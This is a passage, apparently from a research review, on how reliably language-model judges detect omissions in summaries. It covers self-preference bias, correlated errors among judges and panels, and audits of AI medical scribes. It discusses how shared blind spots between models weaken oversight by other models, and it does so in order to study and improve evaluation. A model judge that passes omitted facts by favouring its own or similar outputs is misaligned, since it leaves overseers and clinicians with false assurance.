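The paper is inconsistent about its two headline figures. In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survived the correction. In the introduction, however, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and in the conclusion they say 10.4% remains.

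The detailed results support the introduction. Measured bias fell by an average of 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset that did not involve summaries, and by 93.5% across all 54. The 51% figure fits the 28 of 54 combinations that remained significant, so it seems to be the share of combinations, not of individual examples.

The size of the drop is partly due to the original measure, which counts every vote a judge gives to its own inferior output as bias. A judge that chose at random would score 50%. The smallest judge, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, went from 49.8% to −0.2%, which is about what random choices would produce.

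Some judges still favored themselves, which the average also obscures. In the 28 significant combinations, the remaining preference averaged about 10 percentage points and ranged from 1 to 23. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it was 19 points in general knowledge and 20 in mathematics, though the mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions. Large models again tended to show more self-preference than small ones.

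The correction also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the matched comparison, the effect of reasoning varied. Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference in general knowledge fell from 23 points to 10, but Qwen 2.5 14B's in mathematics rose from −3 to 18. The runs with reasoning used many more questions, so part of each change may come from the different samples.

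### The correction applied to news summaries

For summaries, the correction changed the sign of the measured bias. The third column in this table gives the corrected figure, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

| Judge and collection | Picks its own inferior summary | Picks another model's inferior summary | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
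| GPT-3.5, CNN | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 | 173 |

These figures don't support the idea that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 unfairly favored their own summaries. They don't show that the models were biased against themselves either, because the two inferior summaries may have differed in quality even though both had lost to the same competitor. The substitute summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 for GPT-4, and may have been better than the judges' own.

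Using GPT-5 as the standard could also have pushed the results below zero. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, using a prompt that the researchers had first checked against a small set of human judgments. If GPT-5 shares some of GPT-4's preferences, it would mark GPT-4's summaries as inferior only when they were clearly weak, but would mark other models' summaries as inferior even when they were nearly as good as the competitor's. The judge could then reasonably pick the other models' summaries more often.

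Some of the substitute outputs came from models in the judge's own family. If judges also favour those models, this would have hidden part of their preference for their own outputs. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the same-family outputs, and the results barely changed.

### Judges that underrate themselves

The studies so far asked judges to choose between two outputs. Min and colleagues instead examined scores from the four models that had both written and judged summaries in their benchmark. They compared the score each model gave its own summaries with the average score the other three gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries significantly higher than the others did, and Llama 3.1 70B rated its own significantly lower.

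This method does not distinguish favouritism from general leniency. If a judge gave every summarizer five points more than the other judges did, it would appear to favour itself by five points. The scores also averaged faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, so the result might not hold for completeness alone. The benchmark has human labels for the same summaries, but the researchers did not use them in this comparison.

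Laban and colleagues' study of planted facts did use human scores, and measured only coverage. GPT-4o scored its own summaries unusually generously, but the other two judges scored them just as generously (see the section on length). Something about those summaries other than their authorship probably led all three judges to give them too much credit.

### Model-written and human-written summaries

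A judge might also favor model-written text in general, which would be a problem even if no model graded its own summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* tested nine judges with about 1 to 12 billion parameters (GPT-4o mini's size is an outside estimate) on 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to guides. Each judge saw an article with one human summary and one model summary, and chose the better one. The researchers kept the summaries similar in length and counted a choice only if the judge made it again when the order of the summaries was swapped.

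The judges rarely chose the human summary. They preferred model-written summaries most often when these shared few words and phrases with the human ones, even when the model that wrote them had only 1 billion parameters. When the two summaries were more alike, the judges tended to choose by position. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 1B, was the only exception to this pattern.

Nobody rated these summaries by hand, so the judges may sometimes have been right. CNN's human summaries, for example, are strings of short, headline-like lines, which a judge could reasonably consider worse than connected prose. The researchers also had models rephrase some of the human summaries, but told them to keep as many long phrases as possible. The rephrased versions still had much of the human wording, which makes them a weak test of whether wording alone drives the preference.

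*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports the opposite preference. Its judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each judge saw a source with six unlabeled summaries, one by a person and one by each of the five models. The judge scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked them overall. The main results exclude each model's judgments of its own summary.

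The judges gave human summaries higher scores than model summaries for informativeness, the closest of the four qualities to completeness. They also ranked human summaries above each model's summaries 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than crowd workers did (66% to 90%). A general bias toward model-written text should have made the judges favour human summaries less often than the crowd workers did. The researchers caution that leaving out self-judgments doesn't remove biases that different models share, but this comparison suggests that such biases were too small to change the overall result.

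### What self-judgments change

The researchers also calculated the results with self-judgments included. The first two columns of figures show the human summaries' lead over each model's summaries on informativeness. The last column is an estimate of how much more favorable the model's own verdict was than the other judges' verdicts. Since the model's own verdict is only one of five, it must differ from the others by about five times the change in the lead.

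| Summarizer | Human lead without self-judgment | Human lead with self-judgment | Estimated self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Including one self-judgment among five verdicts shrinks the human lead but doesn't reverse it. Relying on self-judgment alone would matter much more. The estimates average 0.32 points, while the human lead without self-judgments averages 0.36, so the lead would almost disappear if each model were the only judge of its own summaries. (Rounding in the published figures makes each estimate uncertain by about 0.05.)

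General leniency can't explain this average. If some of the five judges are more lenient than the rest, others must be stricter, and the differences should roughly cancel out. But each of the five models rated its own summaries more favourably than the other models did. This still doesn't prove favouritism, because a model may overlook the same fact both when writing a summary and when grading it.

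Adding self-judgments reversed three results, all on coherence or conciseness. The researchers conclude that self-preference shows up mainly where scores are already close. By the same calculation, however, self-preference was largest on faithfulness, averaging 0.71 points, compared with 0.40 on coherence, 0.37 on conciseness and 0.32 on informativeness. It didn't reverse any faithfulness results because the human lead there was too wide.

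### Why the studies disagree

The results probably conflict partly because the judges were asked to grade different things. A judge asked for the "best" summary can put fluency ahead of content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, models came close to people on coherence and sometimes beat them, but trailed on informativeness. A judge that gave most weight to smooth prose could therefore prefer the models' summaries even if it detected that they were less informative.

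The question can't be the whole explanation, because the recent judges also ranked human summaries first overall. However, they first scored each summary on four separate qualities, two of which concern content. This may have led them to give content more weight than a judge that only has to name a winner would.

The recent judges are also far more capable than models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and may be better at noticing what a fluent summary leaves out. But size doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4 was among the strongest models of its time and still preferred its own news summaries to those written by people. Like the smaller models, it answered a general question about which summary it preferred, rather than one about completeness. No study has asked both kinds of judge both questions about the same summaries, which would show how much each factor matters.

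The sources also differed, with *Blind to the Human Touch* using news articles and how-to guides, while *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* included novels, scientific papers, recorded talks and European Union laws. Human writers seem to have a larger advantage on longer sources. On the scientific papers, their lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect a real difference in the summaries, since a model has fewer chances to leave out something important from a short news story.

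## Whether similar models miss the same omissions

A judge can pass an incomplete summary because it overlooks the same details as the summarizer. Suppose a long, routine report includes a half-line order to cross the border, and the summarizer drops it as minor. If the judge also treats the order as minor, it won't check for it and will rate the summary complete. Hiding the author's name would not prevent this, because the error doesn't come from self-preference.

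Two rates determine how many omissions get through.

Undetected omissions = omission rate × judge's miss rate on those omissions

If 50 of 1,000 summaries leave out a critical fact and the judge misses 30% of those omissions, 15 go undetected. If shared judgment raises the miss rate to 80%, 40 go undetected. The number of correct flags would fall from 35 to 10, which a user could easily mistake for an improvement in the summarizer.

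The judge's miss rate must be measured on omissions that the summarizer actually makes. If researchers create omissions by deleting facts, the measured rate may be lower, because the summarizer would have kept many of those facts. A better summarizer's omissions may also be harder to catch, because the facts it still drops are the ones a model would rate least important. If it omitted a critical fact from 2% of summaries and the judge missed 80% of those omissions, 1.6% of all summaries would have an undetected critical omission.

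### Which facts models leave out

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares what different models include in summaries. Thirteen models summarized medical abstracts, parts of scientific papers and meeting transcripts at five lengths, from 10 to 200 words. A shorter limit forces a model to drop facts, so the facts that remain show what it prioritizes. The researchers broke the source content into short claims and checked which ones each summary contained.

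Repeated summaries by the same model agreed closely on which claims to include, with an alpha of about 0.75 to 0.80. Models did not consistently agree more with models from their own family than with models from other families. Larger and newer models tended to make choices more like GPT-4o mini's. A judge from another company may therefore overlook many of the same facts as the summarizer.

Some of this agreement is harmless, because good summarizers should keep the same important facts. But when eighteen experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer questions such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?", their ratings correlated only weakly with what the models included (0.24 on average). The experts disagreed with one another, especially about the astrophysics papers, so a high correlation wasn't always possible.

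The models' summaries also did not always match their own ratings of importance. When the researchers asked the models to rate the same questions, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the summaries included. For medical trials, all three physicians gave statistical results the top rating of 5. The models' direct rating was 4.0, but their summaries implied a rating of only 2.5. A model that tends to omit statistical results might therefore still flag their absence when judging a summary. The study didn't test this, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used.

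### Shared errors on other tasks

Research on other tasks has measured more directly whether models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
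| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After adjustment for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is more like grading a summary because it has no single right answer. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and measured how strongly these differences correlated between models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Coming from the same company added 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The 0.65 may overstate how much the models had in common, because an unusual human rating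 would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of similarity between two models that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy.

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has five options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong answer on another 1%, for an expected agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.40. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

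Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

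Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. They warn that this could weaken panels of judges. But the judges in the study had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas a judge of summaries can check the source.

### Evidence from 2026

Three later studies measured shared errors among models used as judges or labelers. They used the average correlation between the models' errors to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the group.

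Equivalent independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one short text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data.

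| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last three models each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good judges would all be marked wrong on the same items.

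The studies differ on how much model family matters. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of its same-family judges seem to have differed only in their prompts, which would make their errors especially similar.

Capability made a larger difference. Frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models made many more errors. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

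None of these studies, from 2025 or 2026, tested summaries. Kohli's task resembles the step in fact-by-fact checking where the judge decides whether a summary conveys a given fact. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items in one collection, and wrong on 29 of those, or about 9%. People also disagreed on many of the items, so the rate could be lower for clearly worded facts. The studies provide little evidence about deciding what the summary should contain, the step where shared judgment is the greater concern.

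### Using a judge from another family

Fox and colleagues reran two of their eight judge designs on the clinical notes, keeping the prompts the same but using a Gemini model instead of GPT-5.4. The Gemini judges were still weak on omissions, scoring 0.551 and 0.683 in paired discrimination, compared with 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered facts.

On single notes, the Gemini judge that scored both faithfulness and completeness detected more omissions than the best of the GPT-5.4 judges that gave scores. The Gemini judge detected 19.1% to 20.5% of omissions across three runs, with false-alarm rates of 0.9% to 3.6%, while the GPT-5.4 judge detected 8.3%, with 6.5% false alarms. The Gemini judge met the researchers' standard for usable detection but still missed about four in five omissions.

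The change of model family may not have caused this improvement, because Gemini could not run without reasoning, while GPT-5.4 had run with it switched off. On a smaller set of notes, turning on reasoning alone had raised GPT-5.4's paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.670, close to the better Gemini judge's 0.683.

Another test by the researchers separates the two causes better. They ran both models at high reasoning effort, using the prompt that GEPA had produced, on the same 131 notes with an omission and 47 intact notes.

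| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 32.1% | 34.4% |
| False alarms | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.669 | 0.659 |

GPT-5.4 raised a false alarm on one intact note and Gemini on three, so neither model has a clear advantage. This suggests that much of the earlier improvement came from reasoning.

Models with similar detection rates may catch the same omissions or different ones. If the two models' misses were independent, at least one of them would catch about 55% of omissions. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, the pair would catch 34.4%, the same as Gemini alone.

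The test also can't show whether models from the same family share blind spots, because it measures how well each judge finds facts that the researchers deleted. Testing for shared blind spots would require a judge to look for facts that a related model had left out on its own.

A judge from another family avoids having a model grade its own work, and it may be a better judge. But the evidence gives little reason to expect its judgments of importance to be independent of the summarizer's. Even two models from the same family barely agreed on importance grades until they had written definitions to follow, so family is a poor guide to whether two models will judge importance alike. A strong judge from the summarizer's family could be better than a weak one from another family. Users can test both on summaries with known omissions, preferably ones that their own summarizer made.

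### Panels of judges

Combining several judges might compensate for each one's weaknesses. Earlier research found that a panel of cheap models could beat a single strong model at grading short factual answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested whether this also worked for finding poor summaries of news articles. Developers of summarization systems had rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or below as unacceptable.

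The result depended on the models in the panel. The table gives F1 scores for finding unacceptable summaries.

| Panel | Quality | Best single judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet | Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet | Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral 8x7B | Relevance | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral 8x7B | Coherence | 0.69 | 0.66 |

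The panel of strong models did slightly better than its best member, but the panel of cheap models did not do so consistently. The advantage of cheap panels on short answers therefore did not reliably extend to summaries.

This study did not measure completeness. It defined relevance as including only important information, without redundant details, so that rating mainly addressed unnecessary content. In their review of errors, the researchers found that GPT-4 rated some very short summaries that left out key details much lower than the experts or the other models did. Averaging the panel's scores corrected this disagreement. But if the task had been to find omissions, GPT-4 might have been right, and the average would have hidden its low ratings.

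Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested panels of models on completeness in *Who Judges the Judge?* Their system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, chooses a panel from ten models for each summary. For each model, a separate program trained on examples scored by people predicts whether the model's score will be close to the human one, using features such as the length, reading difficulty and topic of the source and summary. The system then averages the scores of the models with the highest predicted reliability, weighting each score in proportion to that reliability. For example, two judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 receive weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so scores of 2 and 4 give a weighted average of 2.8.

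In tests on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, the system's scores correlated better with human scores than those of single judges or fixed panels did. On summary completeness, results improved as the panel grew to about five to eight judges, then declined slightly. The method could help someone who has many human-scored summaries, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same collections, so it may work less well on new kinds of text. One of those collections, SummEval, has ratings for relevance but not completeness, so the researchers presumably used ratings of another quality instead.

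Higher correlation also doesn't show that the panel found more missing facts. The system predicts each judge's reliability from general features of the text, so it can't detect when all ten judges overlooked the same sentence. Kohli found that established methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between a panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. The nine-judge panel in that study never beat its best member by more than 0.2 percentage points on any of the three main collections, although a user wouldn't know in advance which judge was best.

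For omissions, pooling the judges' findings may work better than taking a vote. Suppose one of five judges notices that the border crossing is missing. A majority vote would pass the summary, but a person who saw that judge's finding could check it quickly against the reports. Pooling would also produce more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of complete summaries, independently of the others, about 23% of complete summaries would be flagged at least once. Pooling would still miss the omission if every judge considered the crossing unimportant.

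### An experiment to isolate shared omissions

None of the studies above measures how much more often a judge misses omissions by a related summarizer than by an unrelated one. An experiment could measure this with two equally capable models from different families. Each would summarize the same sources within the same word limit, and both would then judge all the summaries with the same prompt and reasoning budget. The judges wouldn't be told which model wrote each summary.

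People would list the critical facts before seeing any summary and without suggestions from a model, then mark which facts each summary left out. If a model made the list, it might overlook the same facts as the summarizers, and those omissions, which matter most to the experiment, would not be counted.

The results might look like this invented table of miss rates.

| | Omissions by A | Omissions by B |
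|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 45% |
| Judge B | 50% | 55% |

Judges miss an average of 57.5% of omissions by models in their own family and 47.5% of those by models in the other, so the estimated effect of sharing a family is 10 percentage points. Because this estimate compares averages, a more careful judge or a summarizer whose omissions are easier to find could not produce the effect alone.

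A difference could still come from self-preference, where a judge favors its own writing. To check this, the researchers could take complete summaries written by people and delete the facts that A had left out of its own summaries. If Judge A still missed these omissions unusually often compared with Judge B, self-preference couldn't be the reason, because A hadn't written the text. The researchers could also give each judge the human list of facts. If the extra misses then disappeared, the judges had probably failed to recognize which facts mattered, rather than failing to see that they were missing.

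If 5% of summaries lacked a critical fact, the experiment would need about 4,000 summaries in total to find 100 such omissions by each model. Even then, a difference of 10 percentage points would be only about two standard errors, assuming the four miss rates varied independently. Using long sources with tight word limits would produce more omissions, so people would have to read fewer summaries.

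*OmitEHR* includes part of the required experiment, since its clinicians reviewed possible omissions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made naturally. However, Gemini also checked whether its own summaries covered each important sentence, and no model from another family repeated that check. GPT-5 mini, which is from another family, judged importance in one version of the method, but the version that learned from doctors' past summaries found more confirmed omissions. A stronger model might have done better than GPT-5 mini, but the result suggests that human evidence about what matters can help more than another model's judgment.

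## What audits of systems in use show

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually knew what a summary lacked because they had removed it. Nobody has a complete list of what is missing from the summaries a product writes in use. Audits can show how often reviewers find omissions in these summaries, and what kinds.

Much of this evidence covers AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the clinician to check and sign. *One note in three*, a 2026 census of scribe failures by the researchers who built the clinical-note benchmark, covered 142 consultations run through three commercial scribes. It found at least one verified failure in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

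The audit tested real products, but not on consultations with real patients. It used recordings with actors as patients, simulated American encounters and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. The written scenarios didn't inflate the overall failure rate, since 17% of the notes based on them had a verified failure, compared with 43% of notes from the British recordings. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which a clinic's software often supplies. A record might have prevented invented names, sexes and dates, and excluding those errors lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

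### How the census counted failures

Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for a particular kind of failure, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every remaining candidate, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, which by one estimate represent about 265 separate errors, because several passes could report the same error.

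Omissions made up 143 of the findings and occurred in 87 notes (15.4%). In one consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. All 53 findings of missing diagnoses came from one product. In one of these, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the doctor's advice and didn't name the illness. The diagnosis was missing from notes made with both of the product's templates, which suggests a problem with how the product structures notes.

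Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician who helped write the study upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. However, the researchers had mixed in 13 candidate errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians called all of those genuine too. The models may have rejected many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they saw.

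The census probably undercounts failures for other reasons too. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 rated unimportant, and errors it never proposed could not be counted. Omission candidates were also verified less often than candidates for invented content (6.1% compared with 24.6%).

GPT-5.5 later reviewed 40 rejected omission candidates to classify the reasons for rejection. It classified 26 as facts that were unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, 10 as facts stated elsewhere in the note, three as wrongly rejected, and one as spurious. GPT-5.5 had served on the panel that rejected them, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions.

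To measure how much the strictness of the review affected the result, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the same candidates from 115 of the notes again, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of candidates it verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one verified failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the original strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone would have found failures in 54.8% of these notes. The figure of one note in three therefore reflects a particular model applying a strict standard, and a different reviewer could reasonably report a much higher rate.

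### Why human audits find a larger share of omissions

In three published studies with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents act out 11 scripts based on real consultations and then look for errors in 44 draft notes. This study was separate from Biro's experiment with planted errors in patient messages. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) checked notes from 14 simulated consultations against expert-prepared lists of key elements. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 instead of a scribe product, and reviewers again scored the notes against a list.

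| Study | Tested | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Scribe product A | Residents read the notes | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues | Scribe product B | Residents read the notes | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Prepared list | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Prepared list | 86.3% |
| *One note in three* | Three scribes | Models proposed and refuted errors | 23.1% |

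The last column gives omissions as a share of all errors, so it depends on how many other errors a system makes and doesn't show how often it omits something. A scribe that makes 20 omissions would have a share of 80% if it made 5 other errors and 25% if it made 60. The scribes in the census invented many identities and dates, and leaving out those findings would raise the omission share from 23.1% to about 30%.

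The number of errors found also depends on how reviewers look for them. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 16.4 errors per case, while Biro and colleagues found 2.9 per note. The products and consultations differed, but a prepared list also makes a reviewer look for every fact on it, while a reviewer without one has to remember what the note should have said. Biro and colleagues suggest that relying on memory makes omissions the hardest errors for clinicians to spot, especially if they review their notes after seeing several patients.

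The census researchers argue that differences in reviewing alone could produce a spread as wide as the one among the human studies. Their experiment only partly supports this. When they applied four review standards to the same candidates, the omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9%, well below the human figures. Omissions made up only 31.1% of the candidates before any standard was applied, so much of the gap probably comes from how the reviewers searched for errors or from the products themselves. Products can clearly differ, since the same procedure found 55 omissions in 22 notes from one of Biro and colleagues' scribes and 33 in 22 notes from the other.

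Counting notes instead of errors gives a fairer comparison. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians in a pilot at working clinics assess AI drafts of their own notes. The physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes, close to the census's 15.4%. The methods were so different that the similarity could be a coincidence, and both figures are probably too low.

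### Facts that several scribes missed

Anderson and colleagues also provide some evidence that different systems tend to fail on the same facts. All five scribes reported the same 35.8% of key elements correctly, and all five omitted or misreported the same 4.3%. The individual scribes' error rates ranged from 16.7% to 46.1%, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have failed on only about 0.09% of the elements.

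The products therefore failed on the same elements far more often than chance would explain. Some elements may have been difficult, for example because the speech was unclear, and some of the products may use the same underlying model. The figures also combine omissions with other errors. But a fact that one product omits on its own seems more likely to be missing from another product's note, which would make a second model less useful as a check.

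The scribe with the highest error rate, a free product, also wrote the shortest notes, averaging 271 words compared with 446 to 516 for the others. It omitted 34.1% of the key elements, while the others omitted 13.3% to 18.7%. Some omissions were dangerous. This scribe and one of the commercial products both left out an aspirin allergy in their notes on a pregnant patient whose baby was moving less.

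### A government test of scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's procurement agency tested AI scribes before approving them. The agency gave vendors two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. Of the 20 products it approved, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health for at least one recording, and six did so for both.

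These omissions had little effect on approval because the notes' accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could score zero on it and still be approved. Vendors also generated the notes on their own premises, where they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended live demonstrations and minimum scores for accuracy.

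Overall quality ratings can similarly hide omissions. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. They found deleted words or omissions with all six, yet rated every product's medical notes good or excellent. *One note in three* reports that official guidance in England requires health organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions before adopting a scribe, but sets no standard method for measuring it. The review standard greatly changed the census results, so two suppliers' rates may not be comparable.

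### Benchmark thresholds on real notes

This census included the 261 commercial notes on which the two fact-by-fact methods raised so many false alarms. Fox and colleagues also ran the best of their eight ordinary judges on these notes, again using its benchmark threshold.

| Judge | Omissions detected, benchmark | False alarms, benchmark | Omissions detected, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
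|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | – | – | 32.2% | 5.2% |

All three judges flagged more of both kinds of note in real use than on the benchmark, because real notes leave out more. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both settings, but judged an average of 2.0 absent from each real note and 1.1 from each benchmark note. The single prompt's original threshold relied on intact notes scoring 10. On the benchmark, at least 90% of intact notes scored 10, but only 56% of real notes without a verified failure did.

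The new threshold flagged only scores below 8. No threshold for the ordinary judge detected as many omissions with so few false alarms. However, the researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same 261 notes, so it might do worse on new ones. The original threshold's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, which suggests that each product needs its own threshold.

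Even after recalibration, approval is weak evidence that a note is complete. The census found 87 notes with an omission and 388 with no failure. In 1,000 notes with that mix, 183 would have a verified omission. The recalibrated prompt would flag 59 of those and about 42 of the others, so 58% of its flags would be correct. Of the notes it passed, 13.8% would have a verified omission, compared with 18.3% of all 1,000 notes.

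Some flags on incomplete notes may also have been for the wrong reason. The 87 notes with a verified omission contained 284 verified findings of all kinds, so the single prompt could have lowered a score because of an invented detail and still been counted as detecting an omission. The pipeline's flags can be checked against the verified omissions, and 34 of the 45 (76%) identified the same missing fact. Those 34 are 39% of the 87 notes.

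Nobody confirmed these matches by hand, and a stricter cutoff for word overlap lowered the share from 76% to 58%. The unmatched flags may still have been correct, because a note can lack several facts, including some that the census missed.

### Omissions nobody noticed

An audit can count only the omissions that its reviewers find. Claude Opus 5 proposed every candidate in the census, so omissions of facts it treated as unimportant would probably be missing from the results. A judge that overlooked the same omissions would then seem correct. The clinician review of *OmitEHR*'s findings had the same limit.

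Comparing two reviewers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many omissions both missed. Suppose one finds 40 omissions and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's omissions, so its 50 may be about half of a total of 100. Together they found 70, which would leave about 30 undiscovered. This assumes that the reviewers miss omissions independently. If both tend to overlook the same facts, as similar models might, the true total is higher.

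The scribe audits also provide little evidence about the harm that omissions cause in practice. The census examined draft notes and did not measure how many errors clinicians would correct before signing. It included no doctor-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether the scribes omitted more than doctors would have.

Omission rates also depend heavily on what a summary has to contain. In the Airbnb study, the auditor found that about 6% of customer-support summaries missed the customer's issue and about 3% missed a promised follow-up. These rates are lower than those in the scribe studies, but the auditor checked for only two kinds of content. None of these audits covers intelligence or military reporting, and their rates would be a poor guide to it. An intelligence summary may draw on many reports, and a reviewer working from standard headings may not know to look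 for the decisive fact.
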